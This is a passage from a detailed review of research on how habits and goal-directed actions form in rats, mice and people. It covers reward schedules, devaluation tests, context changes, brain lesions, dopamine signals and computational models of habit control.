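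A problem also emerged in Dickinson's own laboratory, where Pérez, Aitken and colleagues (2018) examined why rats press faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules in *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules*. One possible explanation is the correlation between response rate and reward rate. Another is that interval schedules reward waiting, because the longer a rat pauses, the more likely its next press is to earn a pellet.

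To separate these, they used an interval schedule that doesn't favour long pauses. It sets the probability that the next press will pay off at

$$P = \frac{t}{Tm}$$

where $T$ is the intended time between rewards, $m$ is a number of recent pauses between presses (50 in this experiment), and $t$ here is the total time those pauses took. If the last 50 pauses took 100 seconds and $T$ is 40 seconds, $P$ is 0.05. A rat that keeps pressing every two seconds will then earn a pellet every 20 presses, or 40 seconds. Pressing faster lowers the probability and so brings in no more food, as on any interval schedule. But a single long pause barely affects $P$, because it is only one of 50.

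Each of the three groups had 12 rats. At the end of the first phase, rats on this modified schedule pressed about as fast as rats on a ratio schedule with a matched rate of reward. In the second phase, rats on an ordinary interval schedule pressed more slowly than either of these groups. On the ordinary schedule, the pauses that ended in food were 3.3 seconds longer than the average pause, while on the other two schedules they were about 15 seconds shorter than average. Rewarding long pauses was apparently enough to slow the rats down.

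The rats experienced similar correlations across the schedules, and these approached zero as training went on, so the correlation is a poor explanation for the differences in pressing at the end. An earlier experiment with chain-pulling rats found faster responding on a ratio schedule than on the modified interval schedule. Pérez and colleagues suggest that the home-made chain switch may have kept those rats' pulling uneven and the correlation therefore positive, but this is a guess about equipment from decades earlier.

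The 2018 experiment had no devaluation test, so it doesn't show whether its rats had formed habits. The theory predicts that the rats on ratio schedules had, because the correlation between their response and reward rates had nearly disappeared. But rats in Garr's 2021 study stayed goal-directed on ratio schedules, which suggests otherwise. Measuring both the correlation and sensitivity to devaluation in the same animals would be useful.

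The speed of pressing might itself matter, since fast pressing is associated with ratio training. In *Orbital Frontal Cortex Projections to Secondary Motor Cortex Mediate Exploitation*, mice that pressed faster late in training were not reliably more or less sensitive to devaluation. But speed accounted for a quarter of the variation, and with only eleven data points the experiment could easily have missed a real relation.

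### Contiguity and the timing of rewards

Garr and colleagues' results fit better with an explanation based on contiguity, meaning how closely the reward follows the action in time. On an interval schedule with an average wait of 15 seconds, a typical press comes roughly 15 seconds before the next pellet. With an average wait of 45 seconds, the gap is about three times as long. If long gaps make it harder to learn what pressing produces, rats on the 45-second schedule should need more training to become goal-directed, and they did.

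Contiguity explains the 1983 result less easily. When ratio and interval rats earn food at the same rate, the typical gap between a press and the next pellet should also be similar. The ratio rats could still have had better contiguity if they pressed in bursts that ended in food, which would put more of their presses close to a pellet. Hu's results are harder for contiguity to explain, because the frequently rewarded rats in the first experiment became insensitive.

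The two explanations also overlap, because in the Pérez and Dickinson model a delayed reward lands in a later time sample than the press that earned it, so poor contiguity lowers the correlation. Perez and Urcelay describe experiments in which Urcelay and Jonkman trained rats to press one lever for immediate food and another, in a different box, for delayed food. Devaluation had less effect on the lever with the delay, but sensitivity returned when the experimenters then exposed rats to the delay box without food. The original delay hadn't changed, so the rats must have learned something about the lever's outcome that the test had not at first revealed. They seem to have credited the box for the food until they found that the box alone didn't produce it. Perez and Urcelay argue that the correlation model can accommodate this through the empty samples in memory, though the idea that the box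 and the lever compete for credit doesn't require a correlation.

A third proposal concerns uncertainty about when the reward will become available. A timer that always runs for 60 seconds, a 1-in-2 chance every 30 seconds and a 1-in-10 chance every six seconds all produce an average wait of 60 seconds, but the standard deviations are 0, about 42 and about 57 seconds. In 2010 DeRusso and colleagues trained mice on interval schedules that differed in this way. Mice with a fixed wait remained sensitive to devaluation, while mice with an unpredictable wait became less sensitive.

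*Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* counts this result against the correlation theory, since fixed and variable intervals have the same overall relation between response rate and reward. But an animal that can time a fixed wait usually presses little after each reward and speeds up towards the next one. It then presses most in the time samples that contain food, so it experiences a positive correlation. The overall feedback function doesn't show this, so the result in mice doesn't clearly refute a theory about moment-to-moment experience. A general rule that uncertainty produces habits is also hard to reconcile with evidence that predictable rewards promote them, perhaps because the animal no longer needs to attend to its response.

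The same paper offers an alternative in which a habit is a change in how an animal moves between activities. On an interval schedule, a press that follows grooming or exploring is especially likely to be rewarded, because time has passed. Repeated rewards strengthen the transitions from other activities to pressing, until many of the animal's activities lead to it. Pérez and colleagues' interval-trained rats showed the kind of long pauses before rewarded presses that this model requires. The model also predicts the result of an experiment that would test it against the rate-correlation theory, but that experiment had only been simulated, not yet run with animals.

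### Tests with people

How fast people respond does depend on something like the correlation between response rate and reward rate. In *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation between response rate* (2020), participants responded faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules, whether the experiment matched the probability of reward or its rate. Two kinds of interval schedule with the same correlation produced the same response rate, even though they differed in how likely each response was to be rewarded. This is hard to explain if only the probability of reward matters. But an effect on response rate doesn't establish an effect on goal-directed control.

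Perez and Urcelay tested sensitivity to outcome value in three experiments with 290 people in total. Participants pressed two keys to buy shares in two fictitious companies, trading in two cities. In one city they saw the result of each purchase immediately, and in the other they saw it five seconds later. They then learned that one company had crashed and the other was doing better, and went on trading in both cities without feedback. Across the three experiments combined, participants bought less of the crashed company in the city with immediate feedback, but not in the city with delayed feedback. They also remembered less well which key went with which company in the delayed-feedback city, scoring 0.96 out of 2, compared with 1.24 in the immediate-feedback city.

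The evidence is weaker than the pooled result suggests. The preregistered analysis did not find in any single experiment that the delay reliably changed the effect of the crash. The largest experiment, with 198 people, was expected to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting such a change, but the crash had no detectable overall effect on buying in it. A different analysis, chosen after looking at the data, found the expected interaction in two of the three experiments. Even if the effect is real, a delay weakens both contiguity and correlation, so these experiments can't show which one people rely on.

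The experiments in Phil Reed's forthcoming paper, *Reinforcer devaluation affects within-bout responses to a greater degree than bout-initiation responses*, come closer to separating them. Students pressed a space bar to invest in two imaginary countries, each with its own currency. Every press cost one unit, and some presses returned 40. The students counted backwards in sevens throughout, to discourage them from working out a rule. After 40 rewards in each country, they learned that one currency had fallen to a thousandth of its value, and they kept pressing without returns.

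One experiment compared three groups of 50 people with roughly equal rates of reward, between 1.4 and 1.7 a minute. The first group had a ratio schedule that rewarded one press in 60 on average. The second had an ordinary interval schedule. The third had an interval schedule with a feedback loop, in which the computer set the next wait by multiplying the person's average time between presses since the last reward by 60. Someone who pressed once a second would wait 60 seconds, and someone who pressed twice a second would wait 30. Rewards still depended on elapsed time, but faster pressing earned more of them, as on a ratio schedule.

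The collapse of the currency reduced overall pressing in the ratio group but did not reliably change it in the two interval groups. Reed divided the presses into bouts separated by pauses of more than a second. Presses within bouts fell in the ratio group and in the interval group with the feedback loop, but not in the ordinary interval group. So adding a link between response rate and reward rate to an interval schedule made part of people's behaviour more sensitive to value, as the correlation theory predicts.

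A further experiment, with 200 people in five groups, tested whether people have to vary their pace to benefit from the link. Before the main task, one group earned rewards for changing their rate of pressing and another for keeping it steady. Both then worked on the interval schedule with the feedback loop. The group trained to vary their pace pressed less overall for the collapsed currency, while the group trained to keep it steady showed no reliable effect, even within bouts. This is the closest anyone has come to testing the theory's explanation of overtraining, in which steady pressing hides a relation that still exists. However, the check on the preliminary training compared only how long people took to earn their rewards, which doesn't show that one group varied their pace more than the other. This time the ordinary interval group also pressed less within bouts for the collapsed currency.

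Reed concludes that, on any schedule, starting a bout of pressing is a habit and continuing it is goal-directed. After devaluation, bout starts never fell more for the devalued currency than for the one that kept its value, which supports him. But people started few bouts per minute in most of the experiments, so a difference would have been hard to detect. People also paid for each press in the currency they were earning, so pressing cost almost nothing once that currency became worthless. This gave them a reason other than habit to keep pressing.

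Reed cites Garr and colleagues as support for the correlation theory, although their rats' sensitivity did not depend on the correlation. The two sets of results still conflict, which may be because the species differ or because the rats had pressed for weeks, while the students had earned 40 imaginary returns in each of two countries. Reed's training was far too short to show a habit replacing a goal-directed action. At most, the results show what helps people begin to act on an outcome's value, and the correlation could matter for that even if it is not what rats lose through overtraining.

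## How context, surprise and brain circuits switch control between goal and habit

An overtrained rat that keeps pressing a lever for devalued food may no longer know that the lever produces the food, or it may know this but not use the knowledge. A devaluation test alone can't distinguish these possibilities, because the rat presses either way. Experimenters can distinguish them by changing something that teaches the rat nothing new about the lever, such as the test box, the rat's last meal or the activity of a small part of its brain. If the rat then presses less for the devalued food, it must have had the knowledge already. Several experiments of this kind have restored goal-directed control, which suggests that overtraining can leave this knowledge intact.

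### Rewards that always come

*Stimulus Control of Actions and Habits* (Thrailkill, Trask and colleagues, 2018) started from the experiment with the 30-second tone, in which rats stayed goal-directed after 66 sessions. Those rats had earned about 1,054 pellets by pressing the lever. The same laboratory had produced habits after only about 360 rewards when rats could earn rewards throughout the session, with no tone.

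When the experimenters lengthened the tone to eight minutes, overtrained rats did become insensitive to devaluation. The longer tone let them press for longer without interruption, but it also made food more certain. Because pellets became available every 30 seconds on average, the rats got food during only about half of the 30-second tones but during every eight-minute tone.

Their fourth experiment went back to 30-second tones and varied only the certainty of reward. One group could earn at least one pellet in every tone and the other in only half of the tones, but the overall rate of reward was the same. After the rats acquired an aversion to the pellets, the group with certain rewards pressed as much as its controls, while the group with uncertain rewards pressed less.

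The laboratory repeated the comparison in 2021 with six-second tones. If half the tones bring no food, either the rewards must come further apart or the tones must come closer together, and either difference could affect the result. The experimenters therefore ran one version with each difference. On average across the two versions, a habit again formed when every tone brought food but not when only half did.

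These results are hard to explain with the rate-correlation theory. Both groups pressed mainly during the tone, and food came only then, so pressing and food should have been well correlated for all the rats. Yet only one group stayed goal-directed.

### The attention account

Thrailkill and colleagues suggest that rats pay less attention to what they are doing once its reward becomes predictable. They take the idea from a 1980 model of Pavlovian learning by John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall, in which surprise keeps an animal attending to a signal. In its simplest form, attention on trial $n$ is

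$$\alpha_n = |\lambda_{n-1} - V_{n-1}|$$

where $\lambda_{n-1}$ is the reward on the previous trial and $V_{n-1}$ is the reward the animal predicted. If a tone always brings a pellet worth 1, $V$ climbs towards 1 and attention falls towards 0. If the tone brings a pellet half the time, $V$ settles near 0.5. The prediction is then wrong by about 0.5 on every trial, whether or not a pellet comes, and attention stays up.

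The model concerns signals, so applying it to the animal's own behaviour extends it. On the extended account, a rat that no longer attends to its pressing doesn't think of the pellet when it presses, so the pellet's value doesn't influence its pressing. But the researchers inferred attention to pressing from the devaluation results it is supposed to explain, rather than measuring it.

A different rule, which Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975, also fits. It holds that animals attend more to the best available predictor of reward and less to everything else. A perfectly reliable tone would then draw attention away from the lever press. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, a review by Mark Bouton, whose laboratory did this work, points out that the two rules make different predictions for ratio schedules, where fast pressing is a good predictor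 of food. The Pearce-Hall rule predicts that the rat will stop attending to its pressing and form a habit, whereas Mackintosh's rule predicts that it will keep attending. Behaviour on ratio schedules tends to stay goal-directed, which favours Mackintosh's rule.

Neither rule covers every kind of signal. When the signal was the lever itself sliding into the box, Bouton's laboratory found that overtrained rats formed a habit whether every insertion paid off or only half did. The lever may be so noticeable that a few missing rewards hardly weaken its effect. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* had already reported habits after only five sessions with this signal and a sugar reward, even though the rats worked on a ratio schedule. (In one of its experiments, rats were still sensitive after 17 sessions, which the study blames on the unreliability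 of satiety tests.)

A fixed wait for food kept DeRusso and colleagues' mice goal-directed, which seems to contradict the attention account. But an animal has to keep track of time to make use of a fixed wait. *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats* tested whether this effort prevents the habit. Rats worked with a fixed wait of 60 seconds, and some got cues that made the wait easier to track. The rats with cues developed a habit, even though this schedule normally works against habits. According to the study, the cues reduced the need for attention without changing how predictable the food was. The schedule itself was no more predictable with cues, but rats can judge 60 seconds only roughly, so the cues probably made the food more predictable to them.

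### One odd meal

If a habit depends on inattention, a surprise might end it. Bouton's laboratory trained rats at length to press for either grain or sucrose pellets, on an interval schedule with an average wait of 30 seconds. Half the rats then received the other type of pellet for a single session. The experimenters gave rats an aversion to the original pellets and tested them in extinction. Rats whose pellets had never been switched kept pressing despite the aversion, while those that had experienced the switch pressed less.

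In another experiment, the surprise was a meal. All the rats had formed a habit, and some had acquired the aversion. Just before the test, some rats with the aversion and some without it spent 30 minutes in their home cages eating a type of pellet they had never worked for. Among the rats that ate this meal, those with the aversion pressed less. Fullness can't explain the difference, because the rats without the aversion had eaten the same meal. The meal also gave the rats no information about the lever or the devalued pellets, so this is some of the clearest evidence that they still knew what pressing produced.

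The result raises a problem for satiety tests, in which rats also eat a large and possibly unexpected meal just before the extinction test. The meal might turn a habit back into a goal-directed action before the habit can be measured. This could be why the grain-trained rats in the lever-insertion study looked goal-directed after a satiety test but habitual after illness. It can't happen every time, since other experiments have found habits with satiety tests.

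Surprising food can restore goal-directed control even when it comes before the day of the test. Bouton's laboratory trained one response at length in one box and, towards the end, alternated those sessions with training on a new response in a second box. The experimenters expected the long-trained response to be a habit, but it was sensitive to devaluation. In follow-up experiments, it was a habit if they left out the second response or introduced it only after training on the first had finished. Giving pellets in the second box without requiring a response was enough to make the long-trained response goal-directed again.

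### A different box

Moving a rat to a new box weakens overtrained lever pressing. Steinfeld and Bouton asked whether the move also switches the remaining pressing between habitual and goal-directed control. They trained rats in boxes that differed in smell, appearance, feel and location, then tested them in extinction in the same box or another one. A, B and C stand for three such boxes.

| Where the rats trained | Where they were tested | Overtrained pressing was |
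|---|---|---|
| At length in A | B | Goal-directed |
| At length in A, then extinction in B | A | Habitual |
| At length in A, then extinction in B | C | Goal-directed |
| Briefly in A, then at length in B | B | Habitual |
| Briefly in A, then at length in B | A | Goal-directed |
| Briefly in A, then at length in B | C | Goal-directed |

The rats responded out of habit only in the box where they had trained at length. After brief training, their pressing was still goal-directed, and it stayed that way when the box changed. The result in box C matters most because the rats had never pressed there before, so their goal-directed control can't be a memory of how they used to behave in that box.

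The experimenters paired the food with illness in every box they used for testing. This rules out the possibility that the rats disliked the food in one box but not in another. The thesis *Coordination des actions et des habitudes* reports no sensitivity to devaluation when the food was devalued outside the training context, so where the food loses its value can clearly affect the test.

Bouton compares habit learning to extinction. When pressing no longer produces food, a rat stops pressing, but it often starts again in a new box. Extinction apparently suppresses what the rat learned earlier, and the suppression is tied to the place where it happened. Bouton proposes that a habit suppresses goal-directed control in the same way. The rat first learns that pressing produces food and later learns to press in response to the box, and the later learning transfers less well to new places.

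The habit seems to hold goal-directed control back. If the two kinds of control simply added together, and a new box removed only the habitual part, devaluation should reduce pressing by the same number of presses in both boxes. In the habit box it made no reliable difference, although small groups could have hidden a modest effect.

The results are also hard to explain with Pérez and Dickinson's model, since a snack in the home cage shouldn't restore the correlation between pressing and food in the rat's recent memory. If rats kept a separate memory for each box, the model might explain renewed sensitivity in box A, but not in box C, where they had no such memory.

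A change of context doesn't always restore goal-directed control. In *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats*, Kendig, Cheung and colleagues (2016) let rats eat junk food in one context and ordinary chow in another, then taught them to press levers for two new foods in a third. The rats were less sensitive to devaluation when tested in the junk-food context. They had never pressed a lever there, so they can't have formed a pressing habit in that context. Apparently, a context can interfere with goal-directed control because of what the animal has eaten there.

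### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

The prelimbic and infralimbic areas are neighbouring parts of the rat's medial prefrontal cortex. In 2003, two researchers at Cardiff University destroyed one or the other in different groups of rats before any training. Each rat then earned about 500 rewards of one food by pressing a lever in one box, and 50 rewards of another food by pressing a different lever in a second box. The researchers then let the rats eat their fill of one of the foods and tested them on both levers.

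Rats with intact brains were sensitive to devaluation on the lever that had earned them 50 rewards but not on the one that had earned them 500. Rats with infralimbic damage were sensitive on both levers, and rats with prelimbic damage were sensitive on neither. All three groups checked the food tray less after eating their fill, so even the rats whose lever pressing was insensitive had noticed that the food was worth less.

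The intact rats were habitual on one lever and goal-directed on the other, but the levers differed in reward schedule as well as amount of training. The rats earned most of their 500 rewards on the habitual lever under an interval schedule. On the other lever, they earned 50 rewards, working only on ratio schedules after the first few presses. The interval schedule alone might therefore have produced the habit, although the result is often cited as a clean example of overtraining. The infralimbic group was also small, with seven rats left after the experimenters excluded those with misplaced damage.

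The rats without an infralimbic cortex may never have formed a habit, because the damage came before training. Their results therefore don't show that a habit and goal knowledge can coexist. *Inactivation of the infralimbic prefrontal cortex reinstates goal-directed responding in overtrained rats* (Coutureau and Killcross, 2003) describes a second experiment in which the same researchers addressed this problem. They trained rats at length with intact brains, then temporarily silenced the infralimbic cortex for the test. The overtrained rats became sensitive to devaluation again. They had no opportunity to relearn what the lever produced, so the training must have left that knowledge in place.

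In *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour*, Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009) temporarily inactivated the prelimbic cortex to separate its role in learning from its role in performance. They found that rats need this area while they are learning what an action produces, but not for long afterwards. Rats with prelimbic damage from the start may therefore look habitual because they never learned what their actions produce.

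Later experiments don't fit the idea that the infralimbic cortex simply switches habits on. In the experiment with two alternating responses, silencing it reduced the long-trained response and spared the newer one, even though both turned out to be goal-directed. Broomer, in *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior’s Status*, found the reverse of the 2003 result in rats trained so that the same response was goal-directed in one context and habitual in another. Silencing the infralimbic cortex turned the goal-directed response into a habit, but had no effect on rats with only brief training in a single context.

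Broomer suggests that the infralimbic cortex helps a rat switch between two conflicting things it has learned. Silencing it would then produce whichever kind of control the rat wasn't using. This would explain both results, and it resembles the area's role in fear, since silencing it in the same rats disrupted the extinction of a learned fear. The proposal still needs a direct test of whether silencing the area can produce both switches in one group of rats.

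### Two halves of the striatum

The striatum lies beneath the cortex and helps select actions. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) damaged its upper outer part, the dorsolateral striatum, and then trained rats to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules. After they paired the sucrose with illness, intact rats kept pressing but rats with the damage stopped. Both groups drank less sucrose, so the damage had not strengthened the aversion to it.

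In a second experiment, rats with damage to the upper inner part, the dorsomedial striatum, behaved like the intact rats. This experiment couldn't show whether that part is important for goal-directed control, because the intact rats were already insensitive to devaluation. In 2005, Yin and other colleagues tested rats whose training normally leaves them goal-directed. Damaging or silencing the rear of the dorsomedial striatum made those rats insensitive to devaluation.

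Like the prefrontal damage, the 2004 lesions were made before training, so they could have prevented a habit from forming. In 2006 Yin and colleagues silenced the dorsolateral striatum after training and found that rats adjusted better when pressing began to reduce the food they received. This result agrees with the infralimbic one, though the experiment tested the link between action and outcome rather than the value of the food.

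Christina Gremel and Rui Costa (2013) produced both goal-directed and habitual control in the same mice. Each mouse pressed the same kind of lever for the same food in two contexts, on a ratio schedule in one and an interval schedule in the other. After a satiety treatment, the mice pressed less in the ratio context but not in the interval context. Mice with damage to the dorsolateral striatum were goal-directed in both contexts, and mice with damage to the dorsomedial striatum were habitual in both. Because each mouse switched within a short time, its age, overall practice and knowledge of the food can't account for the difference. The context must have determined which kind of control the mouse used, although the schedules also differed.

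Gremel and Costa recorded from individual neurons and found that the same cells fired differently in the two contexts. During goal-directed presses, neurons in the dorsomedial striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the base of the frontal lobe, were more active, and neurons in the dorsolateral striatum were less active. Inhibiting the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted goal-directed control, and stimulating it increased goal-directed pressing.

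The orbitofrontal result may not hold for rats. In *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex dissociates outcome devaluation*, rats with damage to the lateral orbitofrontal cortex still pressed less for a food that had made them ill. But the damage stopped them from adjusting to devaluation when a signal, rather than their own action, predicted the food. Most of the damage was towards the front of the area, and silencing the rear has impaired rats' ability to press less for a devalued food under some training conditions. The two species may therefore differ less than they appear.

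### A dopamine signal for repeating actions

Damage experiments show which brain areas an animal needs, but not how practice shifts control from one area to another. Dopamine neurons are probably part of the mechanism, and their best-known signal tracks reward prediction errors. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a different signal in the tail (rear) of the striatum. Mice heard a burst of tones and went left or right for a reward, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or low.

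Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and it barely responded to reward. This increase became smaller as the mouse learned which way to go, even after the experimenters allowed for changes in its movements. It grew again when they replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Making the reward larger or smaller than expected didn't affect it. This pattern matches an action prediction error, which should be large when an animal does something unexpected for the situation, regardless of the outcome.

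To test whether the signal causes learning, the experimenters triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as the mice chose a side in response to certain sounds. The mice gradually came to favour that side over the session. They showed no bias on the individual trials with stimulation, so the dopamine was not simply pushing them to one side. Stimulation had no effect when it came after the choice, with the outcome, or when no sound guided the choice. The signal seems to strengthen a link between a stimulus and an action, much as in Thorndike's account, but through repetition instead of reward.

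Disrupting the output of the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but the effect grew once mice were choosing correctly more than about 65 per cent of the time. In expert mice, silencing the tail impaired performance, while silencing the dorsomedial striatum did not.

This looks like a mechanism for forming habits, but the main experiments didn't devalue the reward, so a trained mouse that relies on the tail of the striatum may still care what its choice produces. It is also unclear how far the finding extends to lever pressing, which depends on the dorsolateral striatum. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that dopamine tied to movement carries the same signal there, but their recordings from the rear of the dorsolateral striatum showed responses to reward.

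Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) also found evidence that dopamine is not only about reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, they report that dopamine in two other parts of the rat striatum followed errors in predicting neutral cues. But those errors concern what happens to the animal rather than what it does, so they would not by themselves teach it to repeat an action.

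### What counts as a stable setting

People often say that habits form in stable settings. In these experiments, "stable" can mean that the context stays the same, that reward is predictable, or that only one response is available.

Steinfeld and Bouton changed only the context, by moving rats with the same training to a different box for the test. This shows that a habit depends on its context once it has formed, but not whether a rat that practised in a different box every day would form one.

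Thrailkill and colleagues varied how predictable the reward was, and kept the rate of reward equal in the 2018 experiment. Guaranteed rewards promoted habits when the signal was a tone, but certainty made no difference when the signal was the appearance of the lever.

The evidence on whether the number of responses matters is less clear. A second lever kept Kosaki and Dickinson's rats goal-directed, but it also gave them a second relation between an action and a food to track. In *Stimulus control of habits*, Turner and Balleine (2023) trained rats on two responses that each had their own signal but earned the same food. The rats became insensitive to devaluation, and each signal prompted its own response. Having two responses therefore doesn't always prevent a habit, and the protection may come from having to remember which action earns which food. An experimenter could test the number of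 responses alone by giving one group of rats a single lever and another group two, with the same food from every lever and the same total number of rewards.

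## Computational accounts of why control passes to a habit

An overtrained rat can know what a lever produces and still press it without using that knowledge. If using the knowledge took no time or effort and always led to the right choice, the rat would have no reason to stop using it. Theorists have therefore looked for an advantage of stored responses over planning, or for a way that repetition alone could build a habit. The main theories all allow overtraining to produce habits, but they disagree about which other conditions should produce them.

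### A two-step task

Daw and colleagues reduce the lever-press experiment to two steps. At the start, a rat can press the lever or check the food tray. Pressing delivers a pellet worth 1 to the tray, and the rat gets the pellet if it then checks the tray. If the rat checks the tray first, or presses again instead of collecting the pellet, it gets nothing.

A model-based controller, or planner, evaluates a lever press by tracing its possible consequences, from the lever to the tray to the pellet, a procedure called tree search. A model-free controller, or cache, learns the lever's stored value from the tray's, so the pellet affects the lever's value only after it has changed the tray's. The table compares a cache that has a learning rate of 0.5 with a planner that treats a single observation as conclusive.

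| Stage | Cached value of checking the full tray | Cached value of pressing | Planner's value of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 rewarded trial | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| After 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| After 3 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1 |
| After many | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pellet made worthless, no new presses | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the planner's search ends at a pellet that is now worth 0, while the cache keeps its old value until the rat presses again. The cache also learns more slowly in the first three rows. On this evidence the planner is better in every way, so a theory of habits has to assume that the planner has some other disadvantage.

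### The more certain controller wins

In Daw and colleagues' theory, the goal-directed and habitual controllers each estimate the value of an action and track the uncertainty of that estimate as a variance. The animal uses the estimate with the lower variance. Uncertainty here means possible error from not knowing the true value, not randomness in the outcome. If pressing a lever is rewarded half the time, the value of pressing it is uncertain only until the animal has learned that probability.

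Suppose that after $n$ rewarded trials the cached estimate has a variance of $1/n$ and the planner's has a variance of $0.2/n + 0.01$. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern the theory requires, with the planner's variance lower early in training and the cached estimate's lower later.

| Rewarded trials | Cache's variance | Planner's variance | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.020 | Planner |
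| 80 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | Tie |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.011 | Cache |

The planner learns more from each trial, so it controls pressing at first. But its variance can never fall below 0.01, while the cache's keeps shrinking. The two variances are equal when $0.8/n = 0.01$, or $n = 80$. After that, the cache controls pressing, and devaluation no longer affects it.

The result depends on the fixed amount of noise (0.01) added at each step of the planner's search. Without it, the planner would be the more certain controller at every stage. Daw and colleagues justify the noise by pointing out that a realistic tree has too many branches to search in full, so an animal has to skip some, and more experience of the task doesn't remove the resulting errors. Their simulations don't skip branches, but use the noise to stand in for these errors.

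Because each step of planning adds noise, the planner should evaluate actions close to the food more accurately. Some evidence supports this. In one experiment, overtrained rats still checked the food tray less after devaluation, though the effect was significant only when the experimenters pooled the intact rats with two brain-damaged groups. In Balleine's experiment, thirsty rats that performed two actions in sequence for sugar also adjusted the second action more readily than the first.

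The theory can also explain why a second lever helps keep rats goal-directed. In the simulations, the task might change at any time, so old trials gradually stop counting. Suppose only the last 120 trials count. With one lever, the cache's variance settles at 0.0083 and the planner's at 0.0117, so the cache takes control. With two levers, each lever has only 60 useful trials. The cache's variance is then 0.0167 and the planner's is 0.0133, so the planner stays in control however long training continues. A task that changes often has the same effect, because fewer old trials stay relevant.

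### The price of stopping to think

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, objected that the goal-directed system in Daw and colleagues' model evaluates every action even when the habitual system controls the choice, so practice doesn't make decisions faster. Rats do decide faster with practice. Early in training, a rat at a fork in a maze often stops and looks one way and then the other before it chooses. After extensive training it does this much less.

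In Keramati and colleagues' model, the planner is accurate but slow, and the animal uses it only when

$$\text{VPI} > \bar{R}\,\tau$$

Here VPI, the value of perfect information, is what the animal can expect to gain from learning an action's exact value. $\bar{R}$ is the average reward it earns per second, and $\tau$ is the number of seconds planning takes. The right-hand side is therefore the reward the animal gives up while it thinks.

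Information is valuable only if it might change the choice. Suppose a rat's cached values are 0.6 pellets for pressing and 0.4 for grooming. Early in training, there is a 1-in-5 chance that pressing is really worth only 0.1. If so, planning would lead the rat to groom instead and gain 0.3, so the expected gain from planning is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 pellets. If the rat earns 0.05 pellets a second and planning takes half a second, it loses 0.025 pellets to the delay, so it should plan. After long training, the chance of such a large mistake might be 1 in 50. The expected gain is then only 0.006, so the rat should press without planning. But a rat that earns only a fifth as much loses 0.005 to the delay, so it should still plan even after long training.

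Keramati and colleagues simulated devaluation after 40 and 240 training trials. After 40, the simulated animal was still planning, and it immediately stopped favouring the lever. After 240, it had long since stopped planning and kept choosing the lever. However, as rewards stopped arriving during the extinction test, the average reward fell and the animal had less to lose by taking time to think. It therefore started to plan again and adjusted to the devaluation late in the test. Experimenters could look for this delayed effect in overtrained rats by plotting lever presses minute by minute, as Watson and colleagues recommend.

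When two levers earn equally good foods, the cached values stay close together and never become perfectly certain. Knowing the exact values could always change the choice, so the rat keeps planning. Unlike Daw and colleagues' explanation, this one predicts that the rat should form a habit even with two levers if one food is much better than the other.

The model assumes that the planner knows the task perfectly, which is false at the start of training. As Keramati and colleagues acknowledge, an animal that knows nothing about the task wastes time by deliberating. The model also doesn't easily explain how people respond to instructions. People who are told that a coin is now worthless can often override a habit immediately, but the news doesn't change the cached values, so nothing in the model's rule would prompt them to start planning.

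### Habits without values

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed in 2019 that habits contain no values at all and grow through repetition alone. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, use the same learning rule. In its simplest form, the strength $H$ of a response in a given situation changes by

$$H \leftarrow H + \alpha\,(A - H)$$

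where $A$ is 1 if the animal has just made the response and 0 if it has done something else, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. After $n$ repetitions in a row, starting from nothing, the strength is $1 - (1-\alpha)^n$. With a learning rate of 0.01, it is about 0.63 after 100 repetitions and 0.99 after 500, the two amounts of training in Adams's experiment.

The match with Adams results from the chosen learning rate. According to Zhang and colleagues, Miller's group used rates of around 0.001, at which 500 repetitions produce a habit strength of only 0.39 and a full habit takes about 6,000. Under the theory, repetition strengthens a habit, but the theory can't predict how many presses a rat needs.

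The term $A - H$ is large when the animal does something unusual for the situation and shrinks as the response becomes routine. The dopamine signal that Greenstreet and colleagues reported in the tail of the striatum behaved similarly. Reward doesn't appear in the rule, so it affects the habit only by leading a goal-directed animal to repeat rewarded actions. Once the habit is strong, the response can continue after the reason for it has gone.

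Miller's rule leads to an odd prediction about extinction tests. Every press strengthens the habit, whether or not food follows, so any decline in pressing during extinction has to come from the goal-directed system. By contrast, an unrewarded press lowers a cached value, and it lowers habit strength in Pérez and Dickinson's rate-correlation model.

As Zhang and colleagues describe the theory, control goes to whichever system distinguishes more sharply between the available responses. A rat on a ratio schedule, where pressing strongly affects how much food it gets, could therefore stay goal-directed even though it presses more than a rat on an interval schedule. If habits depended on repetition alone, the rat on the ratio schedule would be more likely to form one.

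Zhang and colleagues' model has no such arbiter. The animal's preference for each response builds up until one reaches a threshold. Goals determine how fast each preference grows, and habit strength gives a response a head start. With a large enough head start, a practised response reaches the threshold before the food's loss of value can make much difference. In their simulations, this took about 170 training trials. When the simulated rat had two levers, it divided its presses between them, so neither habit got much beyond half strength and devaluing the food still reduced pressing.

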